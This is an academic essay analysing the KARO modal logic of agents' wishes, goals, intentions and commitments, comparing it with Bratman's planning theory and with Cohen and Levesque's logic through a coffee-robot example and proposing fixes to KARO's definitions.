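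If the task has an end point, the modeller can avoid the problem by adding a basic fact that records the past. "The heating has been on all day and it is now six o'clock" is false until six, so it can be a goal all day, and any plan that lets the heating go off fails to achieve it. Van Linder and colleagues mention that propositions could record which actions an agent has performed, but they leave such propositions out to keep the models simple. The method does not work for a task with no end, because the agent never reaches a state in which it has finished. *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014) treats maintenance commitments, which are promises between agents, as distinct from commitments to achieve something. KARO would probably need a separate operator too.

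### Goals the agent does not know about

The definition of a goal does not contain the knowledge operator, so an agent can have a goal without knowing it. Since K is a normal modal operator, knowing that φ is a goal amounts to knowing all four parts:

K Goal φ ↔ (KWφ ∧ K¬φ ∧ K◇φ ∧ KCφ)

The robot may not know what it wishes for, whether coffee is ready, or whether it could make any.

It is stranger for an agent not to know what it has selected, since selecting is something the agent does itself. But because selecting changes only the list in the current state, an agent may not know that it has selected coffee even immediately after doing so. Van Linder and colleagues seem aware of this, since a later result about undoing commitments assumes that the agent knows what it has selected, which would be unnecessary if this were always true. A simple repair is to have selecting φ add it to the lists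 in all the states the agent cannot tell apart from its own, which is how Van Linder and colleagues update the record of an agent's commitments.

That repair would not affect the other three conditions, two of which depend on facts outside the agent. Suppose the robot cannot refill its water tank. Coffee is a goal while the tank has water in it. If a colleague then empties the tank while the robot is elsewhere, coffee stops being a goal, although the robot's wishes, list and knowledge have not changed. Two robots with the same wishes, list and knowledge could therefore have different goals, which is odd for something that KARO counts among an agent's attitudes. In ordinary language, coffee would still be the robot's goal until the robot found the tank empty.

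Agent programs usually follow ordinary language here. In the design by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an agent drops an achievement goal when it believes that it has succeeded or that a failure condition holds. The robot would keep its goal until it learned about the tank. The programmer has to specify the failure condition, whereas in KARO it follows from the agent's abilities and the results of its actions. KARO lets goals depend on the facts and adds knowledge later, in its definition of intention.

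## From a goal to an intention and a commitment

An agent that knows what its goal is still has to find an action that leads there. KARO therefore defines an intention as a relation between an action and a result:

Intend(α, φ) = Can(α, φ) ∧ K Goal φ

Intend(α, φ) is true when the agent knows that it has the practical possibility of bringing about φ by doing α, and knows that φ is one of its goals. If the coffee robot can tell its present state from every other, both conditions hold with brewing as α and coffee as φ, so Intend(brew, c) is true. Intend(brew, m) is false because a mess is not one of the robot's goals, even though the robot knows that brewing will make a mess.

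This definition of intention is broad. Sounding the alarm and then brewing also leads to coffee, so Intend(alarm; brew, c) is true, although the robot wishes the alarm to be silent. Van Linder and colleagues accept that agents "loosely" intend every action they know would achieve one of their goals. Meyer and colleagues call this relation "possible intend" and say an agent truly intends an action only if it is also committed to it. This seems closer to ordinary usage, since someone who knows five routes to the station does not intend to take all five.

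### Two practical syllogisms

Van Linder and colleagues model their account of commitment on a syllogism that von Wright proposed as the essence of practical reasoning. Their own version is simpler:

| | Von Wright | Van Linder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | The agent intends to bring about φ. | The agent knows that φ is one of its goals. |
| Second premise | The agent thinks it will fail unless it does α. | The agent knows that α is practically possible and leads to φ. |
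| Conclusion | The agent intends to do α. | The agent has the opportunity to commit itself to α. |

The two premises on the right are the two halves of Intend(α, φ). The versions differ most in the second premise. For von Wright, α is a necessary means, so an agent that intends φ and refuses to do α is irrational. In KARO, α is a sufficient means, and there may be many others. It therefore doesn't follow that the agent must do α, and the conclusion only permits a commitment.

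Von Wright's version also covers cases that KARO's does not. Suppose the robot cannot see into its water tank, but knows that it will get no coffee unless it brews. Under von Wright's syllogism, it should brew. In KARO, the robot does not know that brewing would work, so Can(brew, c) is false and the robot has no opportunity to commit itself.

Cohen and Levesque summarized their theory as intention is choice with commitment. Van Linder and colleagues suggest that their version could be "commitments are chosen intentions". In KARO, an agent's intentions are the actions it knows would achieve its goals, and it then commits itself by choosing one of them. The agent therefore makes two choices, first among its wishes and then among its plans. KARO has no rule for the second choice either, so the robot may commit itself to sounding the alarm and then brewing as readily as to brewing alone.

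### Making a commitment

For each agent and each state, the model contains an agenda, a set of actions to which the agent has committed itself. The agent adds to it by performing the action "commit to α":

- The agent has the opportunity to commit to α exactly when it intends α as a way to bring about some formula on its list of selections.
- The agent is able to commit to α exactly when its agenda is empty.
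- If the agent commits to α, then α goes on its agenda, and the agent stays in its current state.

The second condition limits the agent to one commitment at a time. Van Linder and colleagues think of a commitment as a promise to oneself to do α next, and they do not see what two such promises would amount to. The agent might have to do both actions at once or one after the other, and doing the first might make the second impossible. They point out that the framework could allow several commitments, although some of their results would then need checking again. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an agent with this limit "single-minded". (Rao and Georgeff use the same word for a different kind of agent.)

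To follow the robot from a wish to a commitment, suppose the coffee machine is unplugged and the robot can plug it in and then brew coffee. The robot can tell all states apart, and its lists and agendas are empty.

| Stage | Is coffee a wish? | Is coffee a goal? | Does the robot intend "plug in; brew" as a way to get coffee? | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | yes | no | no | empty |
| After selecting c | yes | yes | yes | empty |
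| After committing | yes | yes | yes | plug in; brew |

There is no coffee yet and the robot has a plan for making some, so it only has to select c to turn the wish into a goal. Because this robot has no uncertainty, it then knows that coffee is a goal and that the plan would work, so it automatically intends the plan. Putting the plan on the agenda takes another action.

### How the agenda follows the plan

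A plan with several steps should shrink as the agent carries it out. Van Linder and colleagues model this with a method from the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, who described how a program runs one step at a time. Each step takes an action and a state and gives the remaining action and the new state. Plugging in the machine turns "plug in; brew" into "brew", and brewing leaves nothing. For a conditional action, the first step confirms the condition or its negation, and the matching branch remains.

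When the agent commits itself, KARO updates the agendas for the whole plan at once. It puts "plug in; brew" on the agenda in the current state and "brew" on the agenda in the state that plugging in would lead to. Once the robot has plugged in the machine, the rest of the plan is therefore already on its agenda. KARO also adds each entry to the agenda in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the one on the plan, so that the agent knows what it is committed to.

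This works only if no state needs two different agendas. Van Linder and colleagues therefore require that each cluster of indistinguishable states contain at most one state that results from an action, and that only one action in one earlier state lead to it. Brewing coffee and then sounding the alarm must end in a different state from sounding the alarm first, even though there is coffee and noise in both. They justify this by treating states with different histories as different states.

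If we take the definition literally, the agenda also includes the empty action that remains when a plan is finished. After making coffee, the robot would still have an entry on its agenda and could not commit to anything else in that state. This is surely an oversight, so we assume below that a finished plan leaves no entry.

### What a commitment implies

An agent can be committed to an action that is not on its agenda. Committed α is true if, in every state the agent cannot tell apart from its current one, α can run to completion and α's steps are the first steps, or all the steps, of some action on the agenda. After committing to "plug in; brew", the robot is also committed to plugging in. It is not yet committed to brewing, because brewing is not the first step.

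Van Linder and colleagues state several laws for commitments:

- **Knowledge:** an agent knows its commitments (Committed α → K Committed α).
- **Sequences:** an agent committed to "α; β" is committed to α, and it knows that after doing α it will be committed to β.
- **Conditionals:** if an agent is committed to "if φ then α else β" and knows that φ is true, it is committed to confirming φ and then doing α. If it knows that φ is false, it is committed to confirming ¬φ and then doing β.
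- **Loops:** if an agent is committed to repeating α while φ holds, and knows that φ holds, it is committed to doing α once and then continuing with the loop.

The law for conditionals applies only if the agent knows whether the condition is true. In KARO, a robot that does not know the locker's code Can still open it with "if p then enter 1 else enter 2", where p means that the code is 1. If opening the locker is a known goal, the robot intends this action and has the opportunity to commit to it. Once it does, it is committed to the whole action without knowing which branch to take. It is committed to neither branch, because confirming p is impossible in one of the two states and confirming ¬p is impossible in the other.

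The law for sequences is not quite valid as stated. Suppose the robot knows that the tank is full before it plugs in the machine, but afterwards cannot rule out that the tank is empty. KARO permits this loss of knowledge because it does not require actions to be accordant. "Brew" is on the agenda in both of the states the robot now considers possible. But brewing leads to no further state if the tank is empty, so the robot cannot complete it there, and Committed brew is false. The proof by van Linder and colleagues assumes that the agent could carry out the rest of the plan in every state it then considers possible. The law holds for an agent that keeps that knowledge.

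### Undoing a commitment

An agent drops a commitment by performing the action "uncommit α":

- The agent has the opportunity to uncommit from α exactly when it is committed to α.
- The agent is able to uncommit from α exactly when it does not intend α as a way to bring about any formula on its list.
- If the agent uncommits from α, its agenda loses α and every other action that begins with the steps of α.

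Van Linder and colleagues describe their agents as loyal and diligent, and morally incapable of abandoning an action that they know would still achieve a goal. The robot cannot drop its commitment to brewing as long as it knows that coffee is a goal and that brewing would produce it. Meyer and colleagues present this as KARO's account of persistence. They prefer it to definitions that refer to a possibly infinite future, such as Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, because it only requires checking what the agent knows and has selected now.

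In practice, abandoning a plan can take more than deleting it. John Fox pointed out to van Linder and colleagues that an agent that gives up halfway should often try to reverse what it has already done. For example, a robot that plugs in the coffee machine and then gives up on making coffee should perhaps unplug it. Van Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves this out.

The definition is also too lenient for plans with more than one step. Suppose the robot is committed to "plug in; brew" and knows that coffee is its only goal. It cannot uncommit from the whole plan, because it still intends that plan. But it is also committed to plugging in, and it does not intend that step by itself, because plugging in alone does not produce coffee. It is therefore able to uncommit from plugging in, which removes every action that begins with that step, including the whole plan. To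 prevent this, the ability condition should cover all the actions that uncommitting would remove from the agenda, as well as the action the agent names.

In other cases the agent cannot drop a commitment that it should. Van Linder and colleagues want agents to be able to abandon an action once they no longer know that they have the ability and opportunity to do it. The robot can uncommit from brewing if it is no longer sure of its ability, for example because its arm may be too weak to work the machine. But if it is no longer sure of its opportunity, because the water tank may be empty, it is not committed to brewing under the definition and so has no opportunity to uncommit. "Brew" is still on its agenda, however, and an agent with anything on its agenda is unable to make a new commitment, so the robot cannot even commit itself to refilling the tank. It would be better to let an agent uncommit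 from anything on its agenda that it no longer intends, whether or not Committed is true of it.

Urgent tasks raise another problem. Suppose the robot is committed to brewing and also has the known goal of warning people about a fire, which it could do by sounding the alarm. It cannot commit to the alarm because its agenda is not empty, and it cannot uncommit from brewing because brewing would still produce coffee, so its commitments require it to make the coffee first.

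The logic does not stop the robot from sounding the alarm anyway, because KARO does not say which action an agent actually performs. Van Linder and colleagues say that adding this is the main extension they would like to make. If the robot sounds the alarm, it reaches a state outside its plan, where its agenda is still empty, so it is no longer committed to brewing. The same happens if a colleague switches on a light, which also leads to a state outside the plan. A commitment in KARO therefore lasts only while nothing happens except the plan itself, so it is much less persistent than the rule against uncommitting suggests.

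### A goal the robot does not know it has selected

The robot in the table above had no uncertainty. An agent with even a little uncertainty can fail at the second stage of moving from a wish to a commitment, because selecting φ changes only the current list. The agent may therefore not know that φ is a goal, and without that knowledge it cannot intend anything as a way to bring about φ.

Two starting states are enough to show this. It is dry outside in one and raining in the other, and the robot cannot tell them apart because it has no window. Neither state has coffee, but brewing would produce some in both. From either state, the robot finds only states with coffee desirable. All its lists are empty. The actual state is the dry one, and the robot selects c.

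| | If it is dry | If it is raining |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wishes for coffee | yes | yes |
| There is no coffee yet, and the robot can make some | yes | yes |
| Coffee is on the list after the robot selects it | yes | no |
| Coffee is a goal | yes | no |

Coffee is a goal in the actual state but not in the other state that the robot considers possible, so K Goal c is false. Intend(brew, c) is therefore also false, even though Can(brew, c) is true. The robot has no opportunity to commit to brewing, although the weather has nothing to do with coffee.

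Selecting c again does not help, because the robot stays in the dry state and can change only that state's list. The same holds for any formula missing from the list in at least one state the agent considers possible. Real agents are always uncertain about something, so under the 1997 definitions they could intend only outcomes that the modeller had put on the relevant lists in advance, and their own selections would never lead to a commitment.

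Van Linder and colleagues prove that an agent knows whether it is able to undo a commitment. They assume in the proof that the agent knows its selections, but the result does not need this assumption. Both halves of Intend(α, φ) begin with K, so Intend has the same truth value in all the states the agent cannot tell apart. The ability to uncommit depends only on what the agent intends, so it is also the same in all those states. The assumption would have been useful earlier, in the step from selecting a wish to intending an action.

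### A goal that disappears halfway

The second part of the gap affects even an agent that knows everything. Return to the robot that was committed to "plug in; brew" and could tell every state from every other. It now plugs in the machine:

| | Before plugging in | After plugging in |
|---|---|---|
| List of selections | c | empty |
| Is coffee a goal? | yes | no |
| Agenda | plug in; brew | brew |
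| Is the robot able to uncommit from what is on its agenda? | no | yes |

The agenda followed the plan, but the list did not. The robot is still committed to brewing and still knows that brewing would produce coffee, but coffee is no longer a goal, so it no longer intends to brew. The law that an agent cannot abandon an action it intends is still valid, but it no longer applies after one step, so the robot can drop the commitment. The robot could restore its goal by selecting coffee again, but it would have to do so after every step except the last.

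The overview by van der Hoek and colleagues has the same definitions of selecting and committing, so it has the same gap. Meyer and colleagues avoid both parts of the gap by leaving selection out. In their version, the robot that cannot see the weather knows that it desires coffee, so it knows that coffee is a goal and intends to brew. After the robot plugs in the machine, coffee is still a goal if the robot still desires it. But if every desirable state includes a mess, the robot also intends to brew as a way to make a mess. Their version also does not guarantee that agents know their desires. They refer readers to van der Hoek and colleagues' 1999 article on the dynamics of commitments for the fuller account, which includes selection.

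### Updating the list with the agenda

Treating the list like the agenda closes the gap without giving up selection. The first change below is the simple repair already suggested for agents that do not know what they have selected, and the second is for plans with several steps:

1. Selecting φ adds φ to the list in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from its current one.
2. When an agent commits to α, every formula that it intends to bring about by doing α goes on the list wherever a remaining part of α goes on the agenda.

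With the first change, coffee is on the list whether it is dry or raining. The robot knows that coffee is a goal, intends to brew it and can commit to doing so. If the lists initially agree within each cluster, they continue to agree, so the agent always knows what it has selected. The result about minimal change also still holds.

With the second change, coffee is still on the list after the robot plugs in the machine. It is still implementable, because if the whole plan was practically possible, so is the rest of it. Coffee therefore remains a goal as long as the robot still wishes for it and it is not ready. If the robot also still knows all this, it intends to brew and cannot uncommit from brewing. If it stops wishing for coffee halfway through, coffee stops being a goal and the robot can drop the plan, which seems right.

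A simpler rule would add a selected formula to the list in every state the agent could ever reach. The robot would then keep its goal even if it did something else first, but it would keep the goal too long. Once someone had drunk the coffee, c would be false again but still on the list, so the robot would want to make another cup. KARO has no action for removing a formula from the list. Under the second change above, the selection ends with the plan, since a finished plan has no remaining part.

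Tying the list to the agenda means that the robot can lose both at once. If a colleague switches on a light after the robot has plugged in the machine, the new state is not on the plan, and the robot has neither the goal nor the commitment in that state. A more thorough repair would keep one list and one agenda for each agent rather than for each state. KARO already lets an action change the model as well as the state, so doing a step of the plan could remove that step from the agenda, while a colleague's action would leave the list and the agenda unchanged.

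## Bratman's account of how intentions are formed and what they do

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) developed the view that to intend something is already to be committed to it, whereas in KARO an agent intends an action before it has committed itself to anything. Later logics of belief, desire and intention took their subject from Bratman's book. Van Linder and colleagues do not cite it and take their model of practical reasoning from von Wright, so they were not trying to formalise Bratman's view. The comparison still matters because Meyer and colleagues present KARO alongside the logics that did try to formalise it.

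### What an intention adds to a desire

Desires and intentions can both move someone to act, but Bratman holds that a desire only influences conduct, while an intention controls it. Someone who plans to take a cab at six will normally at least try to take one when they see that it is six. Someone who would merely like to take a cab may still be comparing it with the bus.

Meyer and colleagues illustrate the theory with a trip to Paris. In autumn, someone wants to go to Paris next spring. If the desire is important enough and the trip seems feasible, they form an intention to go, although they have not yet thought about dates, transport or a hotel. Over the next months they choose a weekend, decide on the train instead of the plane, and book a room. Later they choose the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock one, and the metro over a taxi to the station. After the weekend, they drop the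 intention because they have fulfilled it.

Unlike the desire, the intention makes the traveller work out how to get to Paris. Each choice rules out others, so after choosing the train the traveller has no reason to look up flights. The intention also persists for months without the traveller having to decide again every morning whether to go.

### Why agents need plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for not leaving every decision to the time of action. First, people have limited time and attention, and deciding in advance lets them act on careful thought even when they have no time to deliberate. Second, they need to coordinate. For example, Bratman's intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday lets him arrange the rest of his weekend and lets his wife plan to meet him.

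The first reason applies to machines as well. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that in decision theory an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but the theory takes the options as given and ignores the time needed to compare them. Planning programs of the period could find the means to an end, but most were designed as if the world would stay the same while they did so. The longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely the facts it started from are to have changed. The paper proposes letting the agent's existing plans limit how much it has to think about.

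### Partial plans and the filter of admissibility

Plans can do this even when they are incomplete. A plan may cover some hours of the day and not others, or it may settle an end and leave the means open. Bratman and colleagues consider the second kind of gap more important. Someone may decide to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop or how to pay. This is sensible because planning the distant future in detail is often wasted effort.

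Such plans must meet two demands. Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in a plan in time to carry it out. Strong consistency requires that the agent could carry out all its plans together in a world where its beliefs are true. A plan's level of detail affects what it is consistent with. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy a book, since the agent could pay by credit card.

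The two demands work together when an agent chooses the means to an end. Once Bratman intends to fly on Sunday evening, he has to find a way to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has already arranged to see an old friend then, so that option is inadmissible. A cab and a bus remain, and he compares their speed and convenience with their cost. His desires and beliefs still determine the choice, but only among the options that his plans leave open, a restriction he calls a filter of admissibility.

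Bratman and colleagues turned the idea into a design for an artificial agent. One component suggests means to the agent's existing ends, and another suggests new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates about the rest. A second mechanism can override the filter, so that the agent reconsiders a plan when a problem or opportunity is serious enough. Checking for compatibility must take less computation than deliberating, or the filter would save nothing. The filter may therefore have to be imperfect, either "leaky", letting some incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

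### When to reconsider

An intention would be of little use if the agent reconsidered it whenever it learned something new. Bratman describes someone who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. They must reconsider if they learn that they cannot go, but need not if they learn of another reason to go. The difficult cases are in between, such as learning that the tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

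Suppose this person would choose the quartet if they reconsidered. Reconsidering takes time, and they may have arranged the rest of the evening around the play. If the time and any disruption to their plans outweigh the benefit of switching, it is reasonable to go to the theatre, even though someone deciding from scratch would reasonably go to the quartet. A past decision can therefore affect what it is reasonable to do now.

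Nobody can calculate every time whether reconsidering an intention is worthwhile, because the calculation uses up the time it is supposed to save. People mostly rely on habits that determine which changes prompt them to reconsider. On Bratman's account, a habit is reasonable if it can be expected to contribute enough, over the long term, to satisfying the person's rational desires. Keeping an intention because of a reasonable habit is then reasonable too, even when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

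### Why not just beliefs and desires?

Robert Audi and others held that to intend something is to have a suitable combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that a rational person's intentions, unlike their desires, must be achievable together as far as the person knows. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but cannot rationally intend to do both. People also settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, and their desires alone cannot explain why they then pursue that one.

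Paul Grice held that to intend an action is to will it and to believe that one will do it as a result. This belief could explain why intentions should be consistent, since beliefs should be. Bratman objects that people can intend things they do not believe they will do. For example, he might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bicycle.

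Weakening the belief to "I will probably do it" causes another problem. Suppose someone thinks they have a 60% chance of doing each of two things, and that the two are independent. The chance of doing both is only 36%, so they could rationally intend each but not both together. Bratman thinks rational intentions should be capable of combining into one larger plan, which these two could not do on this account.

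These arguments do not rule out every reduction. Bratman calls his case in the 1984 paper indirect. He describes what intentions do and argues that a theory that treats them as distinct states plausibly accounts for it. Someone could still propose a more complicated combination of beliefs and desires that does the same things, but they would have to explain how an agent can settle a question and keep it settled. A strong desire is not enough, since someone can want one option most and still be deliberating.

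### The same features in KARO

| In Bratman's theory | Closest counterpart in KARO (1997) |
|---|---|
| Settling on an end | Selecting a wish |
| Looking for means | Knowing which actions would achieve a goal |
| A plan | The agenda |
| The filter of admissibility | The agent can commit only if its agenda is empty |
| Refining a plan | None |
| Stability | The agent cannot uncommit from an action it still intends |
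| Control of conduct | None |

Selecting in KARO resembles forming an intention to go to Paris, because in both cases the agent picks one of the things it would like and leaves the means open. But unlike settling on an end in Bratman's theory, selecting does not restrict which other ends the agent can adopt. The robot with enough power for coffee or heating, but not both, can still select both, because selection does not depend on the agent's existing goals.

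A KARO agent does not have to search for means to its goals. Once the robot knows that coffee is a goal, it intends every action that it knows would produce coffee. KARO does not require it to commit to any of these actions, so the logic has no demand for means-end coherence. Deliberation also takes no time in KARO, so an agent could reconsider all its options after every step, which removes Bratman's first reason for having plans. His second reason, coordination, still applies, but a KARO agenda holds only one commitment at a time, so it is little help in coordinating several activities over a weekend.

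The requirement of an empty agenda acts as a filter that keeps out every option while the agent has a commitment, including options compatible with that commitment. A robot that has committed itself to making coffee cannot also commit itself to delivering the post afterwards. Bratman and colleagues would call this filter completely clogged. It also has no override, so the robot cannot commit itself to sounding the alarm even if there is a fire. The shorter version by Meyer and colleagues does not state the empty-agenda condition and has no other filter.

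**Refining a plan.** The only partial plan KARO allows is a selected wish with nothing yet on the agenda. The next step has to be a complete plan, because the agent can commit only to an action that it knows would achieve a goal. If the goal is to be at the hotel, the traveller could not commit to taking the train before knowing how to get there from the station in Paris.

A modeller could try to get around this by treating "go to Paris" as a single atomic action, which the traveller could commit to in autumn. But KARO cannot express that taking the seven o'clock train is part of going to Paris. The traveller also could not add the train to the agenda, because the agenda would no longer be empty, or replace "go to Paris" with a more detailed plan, because an agent cannot uncommit from an action it still intends.

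KARO also has trouble with intermediate ends. For Bratman, an agent that intends to be in Paris may come to intend to be at the station by seven, simply because that is a means to it. In KARO, every goal must be a wish, and so must be true in every state the agent finds desirable. Being at the station by seven is unlikely to be true in all of those states. If it isn't, the agent cannot select it, and KARO has no other way to make it a goal.

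KARO is closer to Bratman on the stability of intentions. In the summary of his theory by Meyer and colleagues, an agent abandons an intention only if it has achieved the intention, believes it impossible, or has abandoned a further intention that the first one served. A KARO agent can drop a commitment to an action when it no longer has a known goal that it knows the action would achieve. This covers roughly the same cases, except that the KARO agent may give up as soon as it no longer knows that it is able to do the action, even if it still thinks success is likely.

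The trip to Paris shows what this list of conditions leaves out. Meyer and colleagues say that the traveller keeps the intention unless they learn that the trip is impossible, for example because of an invitation to speak at an important conference. But the trip is still possible after the invitation, which only gives the traveller a reason to prefer something else, like the string quartet. In Bratman's theory, the traveller may then reconsider. In KARO, a better alternative never counts against a commitment. The traveller still knows how to get to Paris and still has it as a goal, so the commitment stands. KARO also has no notion of reconsidering a commitment and then deciding to keep it.

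One could defend KARO's strict rule as a policy for artificial agents, because an agent that never drops a useful commitment might do better over time than one that keeps stopping to compare alternatives. Bratman conjectures that AI designers may be able to judge such policies by their overall results. For people, he thinks a further restriction is necessary, because they can reflect on whether to follow a policy in a particular case. The defence of KARO's rule depends on how often good alternatives come up, which a KARO model does not represent.

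**Control of conduct.** An intention in Bratman's sense normally leads the agent to act when the time comes. KARO does not specify which actions an agent performs, so a robot can have "brew" on its agenda and never brew. Van Linder and colleagues suggest combining an operator for what the agent actually does next with penalties for failing to carry out commitments. The penalties would give the agent a reason to keep its commitments, but in Bratman's account no penalty is needed because the agent has already decided.

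### Is Intend an intention?

By Bratman's standards, Intend is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the robot that is short of power knows that coffee and heating are both goals and knows how to get each. It then intends to brew coffee and intends to heat the building, while knowing that it cannot do both. For Bratman, it would be irrational to hold both as real intentions, but the robot has made no mistake, because it has not yet chosen between its two options. Intend therefore corresponds better to the options an agent considers before it deliberates, and "possible intend", the name in the handbook chapter, is more accurate.

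In another way, Intend is too strict. Bratman describes someone playing a difficult video game who tries to hit a target, doubts they will succeed, and hits it through skill. He thinks the player hits the target intentionally, and that it is acceptable to say they intended to hit it. A KARO agent in the same position does not know that its shot would hit, so Can is false, and so is Intend. The forgetful cyclist is less of a problem, because he knows that he is able to stop at the bookshop and that stopping would get him there. This is enough for Intend if being there is a known goal. He doubts only that he will remember to stop, and Intend has no condition about remembering.

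True intention, which combines Intend with a commitment to the action, is a better candidate for Bratman's intention. The commitment represents the choice that Intend lacks. It is also consistent with what the agent knows, because the action must be possible in every state the agent cannot rule out. In the 1997 version, however, an agent can lose its goal after the first step of a plan, and then it no longer truly intends the rest.

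### Is KARO a reduction?

One reason to call KARO a reduction is that the handbook version defines Intend entirely in terms of knowledge, desire, ability and the results of actions. Two agents for whom all of these are the same must have the same intentions in this sense, even if only one has made a decision. This is very close to the theory that Bratman rejects, with knowledge in place of belief. Van Linder and colleagues also say that goals and commitments arise from wishes, which sounds like a reduction of both to wishing.

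The reply is that selection and the agenda are separate parts of the model. The results by van Linder and colleagues on minimal change can be used to prove that neither is definable from the rest:

1. Take a state in which the robot wishes for coffee and coffee is not on its list.
2. Let the robot select coffee. It stays in the same state, and every formula about facts, knowledge, actions, abilities, wishes and implementability keeps its truth value.
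3. Cc, "coffee is selected", was false and is now true.

If a formula of the kinds in step 2 defined Cc, that formula's truth value would have changed too, but it did not. So no such formula defines selection. The same argument works for commitment, because committing to an action changes only the agenda. The agenda is also separate in the handbook version, so a true intention does not reduce to knowledge and desire there either.

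This seems to me the better reading of the 1997 theory.

Bratman identifies intentions by their role, so a state is not an intention just because it is independent of beliefs and desires. KARO's list of selections fills part of that role, since it limits what the agent can commit itself to. The agenda fills more of it, since it excludes other commitments and the agent cannot always clear it. To capture the rest, KARO would need an operator for what the agent actually does, and a relation between a coarse action, such as going to Paris, and the finer actions that carry it out.

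## Cohen and Levesque, Rao and Georgeff: intention defined and intention as primitive

Unlike KARO, the logic in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) has an operator for what an agent goes on to do, because each of its possible worlds is a single, complete course of events from past to future. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, preference, action and time. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, since Bratman had argued that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman and give intention its own operator.

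Cohen and Levesque want their definition to meet seven requirements, the first three of which are roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, go through them one by one:

1. An intention sets the agent a problem, which is to find a way of achieving it.
2. An intention rules out other intentions that conflict with it.
3. The agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and is disposed to try again if they fail.
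4. The agent believes that what it intends is possible.
5. The agent does not believe that it will never do what it intends.
6. Under some conditions, the agent believes that it will do what it intends.
7. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

### From preference to intention

An agent in this logic considers some courses of events possible and chooses some of them. It believes φ if φ is true in every course of events it considers possible, and prefers φ if φ is true in every one it has chosen. Its beliefs are consistent but, unlike knowledge in KARO, may be false.

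Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the chain of definitions. Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later time, Gφ means that φ is true from now on, and U means "until".

- **Achievement goal:** AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ. The agent prefers that φ be true at some time and believes that it is false now.
- **Persistent goal:** PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ)). The agent keeps the achievement goal until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
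- **Intention:** Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F∃α Happ(α)φ. The agent also believes that it will at some time do an action α that results in φ.

The original definition of a persistent goal has an escape clause that lets the agent drop the goal if some further condition ψ becomes true. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has any reason to. Here ψ is "the door is open". Meyer and colleagues leave ψ out of their version because it is hard to say anything general about it.

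### Why belief implies preference

The agent chooses only among courses of events that it considers possible. Whatever is true in all of those is also true in all the chosen ones, so the following formula is valid:

Bel φ → Pref φ

This condition is called realism. If the coffee robot believes that the heating is on, it prefers the heating to be on. If it believes that nobody will ever repair the lift, it prefers the lift to stay broken. That sounds perverse if preferring is a kind of wanting, so it is more natural to read Pref φ as "φ is true in every future the agent has settled for". A robot that is sure the lift will stay broken cannot settle for a future in which it works. A KARO wish has no such limit, so the robot can still wish for a working lift.

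Realism makes the preference in the simplified definition of intention redundant. Meyer and colleagues explain the definition's last clause as the belief that the agent *can* achieve φ. But each course of events has only one future, so the formula means that the agent believes it *will* achieve φ. It then believes Fφ, and by realism it also prefers Fφ. An agent can therefore intend φ without having chosen between φ and anything else. Bratman's cyclist, who intends to stop at a bookshop but suspects he will forget, does not count as intending to stop under this definition.

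David Sadek proposed a weaker condition, under which the chosen courses of events need only include at least one that the agent considers possible. Belief then no longer implies preference. What remains is that an agent cannot believe φ and prefer ¬φ:

¬(Bel φ ∧ Pref ¬φ)

### The robot's mess as an achievement goal

Suppose the robot considers three futures possible: one in which it brews coffee, one in which it sounds the alarm and one in which it does nothing. The heating stays on and the lift stays broken in all three. The robot believes that brewing makes a mess, and it chooses the future in which it brews.

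| Formula | Does the robot prefer it to be true at some time? | Does the robot believe it is false now? | Achievement goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (coffee is ready) | yes | yes | yes |
| m (there is a mess) | yes | yes | yes |
| h (the heating is on) | yes | no | no |
| r (the lift is in working order) | no | yes | no |
| a (the alarm is sounding) | no | yes | no |

The mess has the same status as the coffee, and this does not depend on the details of the model:

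1. The robot prefers Fc.
2. It believes that if there is ever coffee, there will be a mess (Fc → Fm). By realism, it also prefers this.
3. Preference is a normal modal operator, so the robot prefers Fm.
4. It believes that there is no mess now, so the mess is an achievement goal.

In KARO, adding a desirable state with coffee and a clean counter was enough to remove the wish for a mess. Cohen and Levesque's robot cannot choose such a future, because it believes none exists. Sadek's weaker condition allows this choice, as long as the robot also chooses a future it considers possible. If it chooses one future with coffee and a mess and another with coffee and a clean counter, it prefers coffee at some time but not a mess at some time. This separates the coffee from the mess at the first stage, although the robot's "choice" now includes a future it is sure will not happen.

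With realism in its original form, only persistence can distinguish the mess from the coffee. Suppose that before the robot brews, a colleague shows it a drip tray. The robot now believes that it can brew with or without the tray, and chooses to use it. The mess is no longer an achievement goal, although the robot believes neither that there is a mess nor that there will never be one. So the mess was never a persistent goal, and the robot never intended it. Coffee remains an achievement goal until it is ready.

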